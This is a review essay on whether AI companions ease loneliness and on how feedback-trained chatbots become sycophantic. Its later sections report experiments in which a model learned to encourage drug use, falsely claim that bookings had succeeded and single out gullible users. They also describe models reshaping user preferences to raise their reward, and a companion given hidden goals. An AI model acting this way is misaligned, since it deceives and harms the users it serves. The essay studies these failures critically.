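Someone who depends on a companion may still be happier with it than without it. Whether long use seems to leave people better or worse off depends a good deal on which comparison researchers choose and how long they wait before measuring the effects. Most measure loneliness, usually by asking how often people feel left out or lack companionship, which is different from how much time they spend alone.

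### A single conversation and a first week

The shortest studies have the most encouraging results. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports several experiments in which people chatted with a bot for 15 minutes and rated how lonely they felt. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes the results. A bot instructed to be useless made no difference, and a helpful but unempathetic one reduced loneliness slightly. A bot that was helpful, empathetic and upbeat reduced it most, about as much as talking to another person did. In another experiment, people talked to a bot like this for 15 minutes a day for a week and again felt less lonely. People tend to underestimate this effect, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a report on a seminar De Freitas gave.

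So the relief is real, and it depends on how the bot behaves. But people gave their ratings soon after a pleasant conversation, when relief would be strongest.

### Two weeks to a month

Psychologists at the University of British Columbia tested whether the relief lasts. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Some texted a first-year student they didn't know, some chatted with "Sam", a bot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted each other and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

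Sam did lift students' moods more than the journal did, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners. But students were more likely to return empathy when talking to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects this explains the result, because people also need to feel that they matter to someone, and a chatbot never needs their support. Boine made much the same criticism of companions. The trial can't confirm the explanation because the researchers didn't randomly vary how much support students gave.

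Li and her colleagues don't conclude that chatbots make people lonelier. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, points out that students have many chances to meet people, and that a companion might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person. The trial was also small, with about 99 students in each group, so it would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores normally vary). *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a similar trial with 183 participants, found no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships after 21 days, though people who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects.

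Some studies of real services report better results. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a New York pilot scheme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) mentions South Korean students who used a social chatbot several times a week for four weeks and were then 15% less lonely and 18% less socially anxious. These results are hard to interpret without a comparison group of similar people who had no chatbot, because people often sign up when they are loneliest, and some would have felt better a month later anyway.

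*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial, with 981 adults and more than 300,000 messages. Seven of the eleven researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model they used. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice). The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of mode or topic on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

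People talked for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, with individuals ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28. Those who talked longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent and saw less of other people, even after Fang and colleagues controlled for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness during the month may have led to longer chats rather than the other way round.

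The first version of the paper also reported that voice chatbots led to less loneliness and dependence than text. That comparison adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the mode had affected. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can undo the balance created by random assignment. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the month across all the groups, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

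For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of 12,365 French adults to have a personal conversation with any AI tool they liked every day for 28 days, and the other half to carry on as usual. The AI group enjoyed the conversations, but compared with the others, they became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives. They also ate dinner alone more often and, Osmonbekov reports, spent less time with friends and family.

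*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the pre-analysis plan written before the trial, set out competing predictions. Talking to an AI might help people make sense of their troubles and go back to their friends in better spirits, or it might make them dwell on their problems or become a comfortable substitute for company. The results fit the negative predictions, although the abstract doesn't separate the effect of dwelling on problems from that of replacing company.

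Participants knew which group they were in and kept their own record of how often they talked to the AI, and the researchers never saw the conversations. The instruction to discuss feelings and concerns every day may itself have encouraged brooding. The harm could also be quite small. The researchers planned for about 4,000 people to finish in each group, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, or about an eighth of a point on a ten-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 2 points. The British Columbia trial could not have detected a harm that small, so the two results don't contradict each other.

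In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI sites. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, saw more people in person and felt better supported. An effect of that size would move someone of median loneliness past about four people in a hundred. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group's mood and wider well-being didn't change. Similarly, four weeks of using warm AI models brought no lasting benefit in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

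Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Without it, some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Ines likewise used her assistant for work emails in her first month, and without it she might have had to ask the person at the next desk. But only about 8% of the two-week group's written answers mentioned turning to people for help they would have sought from AI, while 42% described little or no change in their social lives.

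The trial has weaknesses too. Dropout was 26% in the one-day group and 14% in the two-week group, and nearly a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had used AI during that time. People in the two-week group could earn $80 for giving up AI, while the others could earn less than $6. Zhao and colleagues also enrolled only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which may have excluded those who relied on AI most.

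### A year of ordinary use

These trials lasted a month at most. To learn about longer use, researchers have had to follow people who chose it for themselves.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. In this study, which PsyPost described, loneliness and chatbot use seemed to feed each other, but the evidence for each direction comes from a different measure. When people used chatbots more for company, they later scored worse on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Folk and Dunn found no significant effect in the other direction on that measure, so the claim that chatbots made these people lonelier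 depends on the single question.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it intensively at the start mostly still did, and also confided in it more. People who kept up heavy use had slightly lower well-being, and spending less time with other people accounted for most of that link. The effects were very small. Each extra standard deviation of use at the start was associated, through continued use, with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later.

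Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether the chatbot replaced company or made up for a lack of it. They also lost 63% of their sample, mostly because people had left the website that recruited them. Those who returned tended to have been unhappier and lighter users at the start, and the researchers could correct only for the differences they had measured. Four of the six researchers in the deactivation trial also worked on this study, so the two are not fully independent.

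An earlier study from the same Stanford group combined a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users with nearly 465,000 messages that some of them donated. Fewer than 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but more than half described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. ICT&health reports that heavy use went with lower well-being among people who used the chatbots mainly for company and had few friends or relatives offline, but not among users in general. The study surveyed people only once, so it can't show whether the chatbots harmed these people or attracted people who were already unhappy.

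HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes how a team led by Aalto University in Finland collected the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users, from a year before each person first mentioned the app to a year after. Compared with similar Reddit users, the Replika users wrote more about relationships afterwards, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The researchers also interviewed 18 users, some of whom had practised difficult conversations with the AI before having them with people. However, a person's first mention of Replika may not mark when they started using it, and it may come during a crisis. Many interviewees had turned to an AI during a period of grief or loneliness, or after a break-up.

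Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, asked instead whether different kinds of user fare differently. They surveyed 467 people in the United States and Britain who used AI socially, three-quarters of them with a general assistant, and sorted them into five groups, ranging from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people who had an intimate bond with it. The closer the bond, the more the relationship met people's need to feel cared for and connected, but the groups differed only slightly in how lonely they were. A companion may therefore give someone a satisfying relationship without making the rest of her life less lonely, though this was also a single survey. An earlier study that Sahandi and Banks list sorted chatbot users by use, loneliness and problematic use, and its seven groups included both "Fulfilled Dependent" and "Lonely Light" users, so heavy reliance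 and loneliness don't always go together.

### How selection can produce the link

Lonely people have more reason to use a companion, so studies of ordinary use could find a link between heavy use and loneliness even if companions had no effect. In an invented example, a chatbot has no effect on any of 1,000 people, 200 of whom are lonely. If 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the others become heavy users, 43% of the heavy users are lonely, compared with 16% of everyone else.

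| | Heavy users | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not lonely | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Share who are lonely | 43% | 16% | 20% |

Heavy users are more than two and a half times as likely to be lonely as everyone else, although the chatbot has harmed nobody. Even if it helped 15 of the 60 lonely heavy users stop being lonely, 32% of heavy users would still be lonely, twice the share among everyone else.

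Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people who were equally lonely at the start, as Fang and colleagues did. This doesn't account for changes during the study. If a woman's partner leaves her in the second week, she may feel lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, and her answers will look like those of someone the chatbot made lonely.

Studies of whether AI companions make people lonelier need to account for how lonely users already felt, as well as how isolated they were. The French research centre Crédoc found that 23% of people under 40 in France use AI as psychological support, a friend or a romantic partner. These users have busier social lives than average but still feel lonely. If they had felt lonely all along, a study that matched them with non-users by how often they saw friends would make the AI look harmful.

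A companion's effects may also depend on whether people choose to use it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes another trial, in which people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days about personal, impersonal or open-ended subjects. As its title indicates, support from the AI was better only for people who would have chosen it. If so, the French trial may overstate the harm to people who confide in an AI by choice, since its participants were told to do so whether they wanted to or not.

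### Why the trials disagree

Selection can't explain the differences between the randomised trials. Much of the disagreement comes from what they compared the AI with.

| Comparison | Trial | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation with a person | De Freitas and colleagues | About the same relief |
| Two weeks of texting a person | UBC Psychology | Lower with the person |
| Two weeks of writing a journal | UBC Psychology | No real difference |
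| Four weeks with another version of the chatbot | Fang and colleagues | No significant difference |
| Four weeks of life as usual | Fréget and colleagues | Higher with the AI |
| Two weeks without AI | Zhao and colleagues | Lower without AI |

The first two rows differ mainly in duration. In 15 minutes, a chatbot can comfort someone as well as a stranger can, but after two weeks of daily messages the stranger may have become an acquaintance. In the British Columbia trial, the students who had texted another student were the most likely to continue afterwards.

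The benefits of an AI conversation may also appear sooner than the harms. Researchers who survey Ines at midnight will record her relief, but they may have to count her dinners with colleagues a month later to see the harm. People in the French trial enjoyed their conversations but also ate alone more often.

The average can also stay the same when some people improve and others get worse. If 90 people in 100 felt 0.1 points better and the other ten felt 0.9 points worse, the average change would be zero. Researchers disagree about who might be worse off. The Stanford survey suggests it is people with few friends who want company from the AI, but Dunn suspects that isolated people might benefit most. Both could be right, since isolated people may be unhappier than others but still better off than they would be without a companion. None of the trials in the table specifically recruited isolated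 people.

### What each view can claim

The French trial supports Kirk and colleagues' view the most. People enjoyed the conversations but had less company outside them, which tests of single replies wouldn't have shown. Still, the evidence for lasting harm is weak, because the trials were short and the year-long studies can't rule out selection effects. The deactivation trial also complicates Kirk and colleagues' account of how harm happens. They attribute it to social cues and a growing bond, but participants in that trial mostly asked ChatGPT for practical help. These participants may have seen less of other people simply because they no longer needed to ask them for help.

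Defenders of user choice can point out that the relief is real, that the measured harms are mostly small, and that the trials don't describe people like Vera, whose alternative to the chatbot was her dogs. But the French result weakens their case. In that large trial, people who liked talking to an AI still ended up lonelier on average than people who hadn't been asked to talk to one, so enjoying the conversations is a poor guide to whether they help. Users need to know this to make an informed choice. They might reasonably carry on, but a company that advertised its companion as a cure for loneliness would have little support for the claim beyond the first week.

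Critics of the companies have less evidence, because none of these trials varied how a company makes its money. Participants in the French trial could use any tool they liked, so their results can't show whether a product that profits from long conversations does more harm than one that doesn't. The proposal to make assistants behave like tools also looks incomplete, because people in the deactivation trial mostly used ChatGPT as a tool and still became less lonely without it. Zhao and colleagues suggest designing assistants that bring people together, for example by helping them find common ground. Ines's assistant could have done this by telling her which colleague to ask.

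### A trial that would decide more

A more useful trial would last a year and include isolated people as well as a general sample. Researchers would randomly assign some people to use a companion, some to carry on as usual and some to get regular calls from a volunteer, which a charity or health service could realistically offer a lonely person instead. They would ask about loneliness both straight after conversations and on days when people hadn't used the companion, and count how often people ate with or met others.

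They could also measure the effect of choosing. Before the study began, they would let a random half of the participants pick among the three options and assign the other half as before. Everyone would say at the start which option they preferred. If the people who wanted a companion did well with it in both halves, and the people who didn't want one did badly with it, that would support the view that adults can judge this for themselves. If even the people who wanted one became lonelier than similar people who got the volunteer's calls, that would count heavily against that view.

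The researchers would need about 1,570 people to finish in each group, or 4,700 across the three assigned groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.10 standard deviations in the deactivation trial. If people dropped out as fast as they did in the Character.AI study, the researchers would have to start with about 12,700 people in the assigned half alone. The French trial had nearly that many, but it had to keep them for only four weeks.

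## Does the companion change what its user wants and believes?

Participants in that trial would first say which option they preferred, and a year later they would say how their lives were going. By then a companion might have changed what they wanted from their lives, and so changed the standard they used to judge them. Kirk and colleagues treat this as a central difficulty in aligning an AI with one person. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, had already described the problem mathematically.

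### An AI that can change its own judge

In the standard model of alignment, an AI acts and a fixed reward function scores what it does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make the score depend on the state of the person giving it, which they write as θ (theta). This state covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and anything else that affects how she rates the AI. In slightly simplified notation:

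R(θ, a) = the score that a person in state θ gives to action a

The AI's actions can also change θ. It can therefore raise its score either by doing something the person likes better or by changing her preferences so that she likes what it already does.

Suppose Ines's assistant can either keep her chatting every evening or nudge her to see friends. Her state in January is θ₀, and a month of nightly chatting would change it to θ₁. Her monthly scores out of 10 are invented.

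| Action | Ines as she was (θ₀) | Ines as she becomes (θ₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep her chatting | 4 | 9 |
| Nudge her towards friends | 7 | 7 |

Both versions of Ines think well of the nudging. Which action is better over six months still depends on whose scores count.

| Whose scores count | Chatting | Nudging | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines as she was in January | 6 × 4 = 24 | 6 × 7 = 42 | Nudging |
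| Ines as she is at the end | 6 × 9 = 54 | 6 × 7 = 42 | Chatting |
| Ines as she is in each month | 4 + (5 × 9) = 49 | 6 × 7 = 42 | Chatting |

The last rule rewards the assistant for changing her, even though it sounds fairest because she scores each month as she lives through it. The reward grows with time, so nudging wins 14 to 13 over two months, but chatting wins 22 to 21 over three. The same thing happens in Carroll and colleagues' example, where Bob hates being shown conspiracy theories until he has seen enough to become a believer, and then wants more. A system that adds up his scores as they arrive will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

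Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous, meaning that no course of action is best by the standards of every person the user might become. They argue that existing training methods still apply a standard that nobody chose. Systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the month-by-month rule. Training on people's ratings of replies resembles the rule that favours the final self, because people rate a reply after it has affected them. These comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions, so they identify an incentive but don't prove that it shapes any particular product's behaviour.

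Siding with January's Ines also has a drawback. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a man called Charlie wants while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. It then goes on encouraging those habits after he might have begun to question them. Likewise, if Ines had decided in January that she was no good at making friends, an assistant that stuck to her January views would help her avoid people.

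Developers could also limit training to short-term rewards. A system trained only on the user's next reaction has no incentive to change them slowly. However, some influence gets a good reaction immediately and does harm later. Clickbait, for example, attracts clicks but gradually erodes readers' trust, and a system trained only on immediate reactions won't account for that loss. Flattery from a companion could follow the same pattern.

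Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules and found that each one either permits influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be much use. Their most cautious rule allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no AI. If both versions of Ines gave life without the assistant a 5, this rule would allow the nudging but forbid the endless chatting, because January's Ines gives the chatting a 4. But if the later Ines had come to dislike being nudged and gave the nudging a 4 too, the rule would allow only an assistant that did nothing.

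Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how the person would have changed without the AI. The trials estimate that change with a group that carries on as usual. The estimate is an average, though, so it can't show how one person, such as Ines, would have changed without the app.

### What thumbs-up ratings teach a model

Training on users' ratings can cause problems without changing what users want or believe, because people already tend to like agreement. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of chatbots' verbal habits, reports Sharma and colleagues' finding that replies matching a user's stated view often earn higher ratings, so training on those ratings can make a model less truthful.

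In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its maker had already trained to be safe, talk with simulated users. An AI model played each user and rated the replies. The researchers trained Llama to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. This method needs only single replies marked good or bad, which is the kind of data a thumbs-up button collects.

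Harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles. In conversations resembling therapy, simulated users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated the chatbot highly if it supported them. The trained model encouraged them. In another setting, the chatbot tried and failed to book a flight or ticket, and users who learned of the failure rated it poorly. The trained model told users that the booking had gone through.

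Williams and colleagues reran the therapy experiment with only 2% of simulated users rewarding encouragement to take drugs, since not all real users would. Each user had a short personal background, which for the 2% implied that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model gave harmful encouragement to those users and sensible advice to nearly everyone else. It still did this when the backgrounds didn't describe anyone as gullible, because other cues were enough to tell these users apart. A companion has such cues by design, since its software keeps notes about the user's life.

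Adding safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then steered users away from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, though such reasoning may not reflect how a model produces its answer.

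Williams and colleagues used no real people and chose settings where they expected trouble. Their experiments therefore show what this kind of training can produce, and that ordinary tests may miss it, but do not measure how common it is. They also trained over only one or two exchanges at a time, because training over as many as ten was too unstable to add much harm. The experiments therefore did not test the gradual reshaping of a person that Carroll and colleagues describe in theory.

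### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A case involving real users followed a few months later. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions overnight on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

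OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

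Before the release, OpenAI was in a similar position to the tester who reads Ines's replies one at a time and passes them all. The standard test results looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have blocked the release, and it sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision and acknowledged that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work.

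The explanation fits Williams and colleagues' results well, but it is the company's own early assessment. Because the company made several changes at once, outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### Whether warmth costs accuracy

The update combined a friendlier personality with worse judgement, and researchers disagree about whether one causes the other. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the steering that made a model warmer also made it much more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the link directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took real chatbot conversations, had the replies rewritten to be warmer without changing their content, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the results. They then asked the models questions with known answers about general facts, common misconceptions,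 conspiracy theories and medicine.

Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to about 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that the Earth is flat. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the increase in errors. To check whether any further training would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the replies. Their error rates rose by at most 3 points, and in some cases fell by as much as 13.

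Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), object that the better control is the same conversations in their original tone. They trained three small models on a larger set of 15,870 conversations and found that the original replies made the models worse by about as much as the warm ones did. Llama-3.1-8B's score on a truthfulness test fell from 74% to 65% with either version, and a DeepSeek model's score in mathematics fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and 59% with the warm ones. They conclude that training on casual chat makes a model worse at answering factual questions, whatever the tone of the chat.

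They then trained the models on a smaller set of examples that matched the tests, and most of the damage disappeared. But training on uniformly warm replies lowered all three models' scores, from 50% to 27% in the worst case, on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true. All three did better when trained to be warm in emotional support and plainer on subjects such as mathematics and medicine than when trained to be uniformly warm. The test has only 125 questions, so the figures are rough.

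The size of the models may explain much of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and small models seem to lose skills easily when they are trained further. Ibrahim and colleagues' smallest model also lost general knowledge. Their cold-trained models were much larger and mostly kept their accuracy, which makes it harder to attribute the losses to the training itself. But a cold, direct style might improve accuracy by itself, so the cleanest test would be to train Ibrahim and colleagues' larger models on Shi and colleagues' neutral replies.

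Distressed users may get worse answers even from a model that hasn't been made warmer. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions. The original Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes pointed people to crisis services instead of answering. The emotional remarks also made models more honest on the pressure test, so distress doesn't always make a model tell people what they want to hear.

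### Current models under pressure

Most of these experiments used older models. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight recent ones, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. An AI model played a user who sent five messages, reacting to each reply and pressing for a favoured answer. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review wanted help to justify manipulating test data. Another AI model judged whether the assistant had given way, overpraised the user or otherwise favoured them without good reason. The judge separately assessed whether the assistant had responded properly to the user's feelings.

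The eight models failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test it, and five failed in roughly half or more. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27%. Ordinary users would see lower rates, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and, where they could, kept the ones another model had failed.

An instruction to put accuracy first cut Astra's failures to 3% and Gemini's from 64% to 7%. But it also made the replies colder. Gemini failed to respond properly to the user's feelings in 42% of the conversations that tested this, up from 5.5%. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a longer instruction that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. On the four models they tried, it cut sycophancy by about half or more without making their replies colder, though they had tuned it to their own scoring rules. So a companion can be accurate without being cold, though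 developers who aim only at accuracy may end up with a cold one.

### What agreement does to people's judgement

A sycophantic reply matters more if people act on it. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* describes a 2026 study in which 11 models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did in response to comparable accounts. This is a relative increase, so if people had endorsed 40 actions in 100, the models would have endorsed about 60. The study also included three experiments with 2,405 participants, from which the review concludes that people's satisfaction with a reply and their later social judgements can move in opposite directions.

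Training an assistant on its user's ratings creates a particular problem for advice about other people. Suppose Ines has snapped at her sister and asks the assistant whether she was in the right. A reply that takes her side will feel supportive, and she may give it a thumbs-up. Her sister, who might have described the quarrel differently, doesn't get to rate the reply. Training on Ines's ratings would therefore favour a reply that leaves the quarrel unresolved, even if Ines would be glad a year later to have apologised.

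The trials by Kirk and colleagues and Fang and colleagues followed people for four weeks, but mainly measured feelings and habits, not how well people judged their own conduct. They therefore can't show how hundreds of agreeable replies affect people's judgement. People might learn to discount a companion that always agrees, as they do a flattering colleague. Or they might trust it more as it becomes familiar, as Kirk and colleagues expect.

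### False beliefs in long conversations

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. A chatbot could strengthen a delusion by agreeing with it. Suppose a man thinks there is a one-in-five chance that his neighbours are watching him. He describes his reasons to a chatbot, which agrees that it sounds suspicious. He treats this agreement as a friend's honest opinion, twice as likely if the suspicion is true as if it is false, so his odds double from 1:4 to 2:4. After five such conversations the odds are 8:1, and he is 89% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed with him either way, its replies are not evidence, and he should still think the chance is one in five.

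There are reports of chatbots having effects like this. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy responded to a *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* mentions a test in which the withdrawn version of GPT-4o gave approving responses to acute psychotic episodes.

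These reports and the experiments on sycophancy show that chatbots sometimes endorse false and even delusional beliefs, and that some people have become seriously unwell while using them. They don't show that the chatbot caused the illness. The early stages of psychosis may themselves lead someone to sleep little, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night. A chatbot could also make an illness worse or bring it on sooner without being its original cause.

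Individual cases can't settle this, because a service that large will have many users who fall ill for other reasons. If one person in 10,000 had a first psychotic episode each year regardless of chatbots, there would be 50,000 such cases a year among 500 million users. Researchers would need to know whether the rate is higher among heavy users than among similar people, and whether it depends on how agreeable the chatbot is. The April 2025 update could help answer this, because it made the same product more agreeable for a few days and then less so. Someone with access to the conversations, which OpenAI holds, could check whether users who were already expressing odd beliefs became more certain of them that week than in the weeks before and after.

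Until someone does this, it makes sense to treat the risk as serious for people prone to psychosis and unknown for everyone else. Developers don't need proof of causation to train a model not to respond approvingly to a psychotic episode.

### What the user does to the companion

The user also influences the companion, and this can happen without further training. At the start of a conversation, most of the text the model works from may be the developer's persona instructions. After an hour, most of it is the conversation, including the user's opinions, moods and turns of phrase, and the model's replies to them. Since the model continues text in keeping with what came before, its character can drift from the instructions and come to mirror the user.

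Kirk and colleagues found that a sudden request from a simulated user was enough to change the manner of models that had only instructions to keep it steady. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply. If failures had been spread evenly over the five replies, 80% would have come after the first. The difference suggests some drift, although the simulated users also pressed harder as the conversation went on. A five-reply conversation is also very short compared with the months that some people spend with a companion.

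The persona a user picks can also affect how often the companion agrees with them. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small models 275 different personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. They used a personality questionnaire to measure how agreeable each persona was, then had it respond to thousands of opinions from users who asked for agreement. In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often.

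Yet most models agreed with users less when given a persona than without one. Llama 3.1 8B's average agreement score fell from 0.36 to 0.05, where 1 means agreeing every time. A defined character may make a model's answers depend less on the user's opinion. But the average includes many disagreeable characters that few people would choose as companions, and people who design a gentle, devoted partner are choosing from the more agreeable end of the range. They may later take its agreement as a second opinion, even though they wrote the character themselves.

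### Whether the chatbot has an agenda

The developer's instructions can also give a companion aims that the user doesn't know about. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion called Day and gave it a hidden goal for each conversation. Twenty-two adults talked to it over a month, for about 75 hours in all. Afterwards the researchers interviewed them and gradually revealed Day's instructions, its goals and the profiles it had built of them.

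Participants felt that control of the conversation shifted from turn to turn. They could leave at any time, give short answers or test Day with nonsense, while Day could press a point or change the subject. When it kept asking about their feelings, some felt pushed and were more inclined to think it had intentions of its own. When it said it was bored and moved on, they felt it was taking over, and one woman said, "It has a mind of its own."

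Learning about the hidden goals made some participants feel more in control and left others disenchanted. Yun and colleagues therefore suggest showing users a companion's current aims and what it remembers only when they ask. The study had too few participants to show how most users would react, but it does show that people can notice a companion steering a conversation without knowing its goal.

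Such a feature could show Ines that her assistant had instructions to keep her talking, but it couldn't reveal a tendency that came from training, because that wouldn't appear in the instructions. The flattery in the April 2025 update came from training, and OpenAI itself had missed it.

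## Does memory serve the person or distort the answers?

The notes that a companion's software keeps about its user also shape its replies. Users can often read these notes, unlike tendencies that came from training. But the software inserts the notes before a user's question without showing them in the conversation, so she may not notice when they have biased the answer.

### How a companion remembers

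Persistent memory works in four steps:

1. Extraction. During a conversation or after it, a language model picks out details that look useful for later, such as "vegetarian" or "sleeps badly".
2. Storage. The software keeps these details as a list of short statements or a running profile. It may also keep the old chats in searchable form.
3. Selection. When the user writes again, the software takes either all the notes or only those that seem relevant.
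4. Insertion. The software adds the chosen notes to the hidden instructions as ordinary text, ahead of the user's message. The model then writes a reply to all of it.

Many systems select notes with a second program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The software compares the user's message with every note and keeps those whose similarity passes a threshold. This finds notes on the same subject as the message, but not all of them should affect the answer.

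*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models misuse stored notes, reports that the leading assistants seem to use a simpler method and insert the same notes into every new conversation. Services have since changed. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that ChatGPT's first memory feature, in April 2024, relied on users telling it what to remember. ChatGPT now also uses a background process called "dreaming", which combines details from many chats without being asked.

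The help pages for ChatGPT, Claude and Replika describe quite different systems.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Replika |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it draws on | Past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail | Notes sorted by topic, and on paid plans a search of past chats | Listed facts, and a deeper layer based on patterns in the whole history |
| What the user can read | A summary that may omit things, and some of the sources behind a reply | Every saved topic | The listed facts |
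| What the user can change | Correct or delete notes, or ask ChatGPT not to mention something | Edit or delete any topic | Add, edit or delete listed facts |

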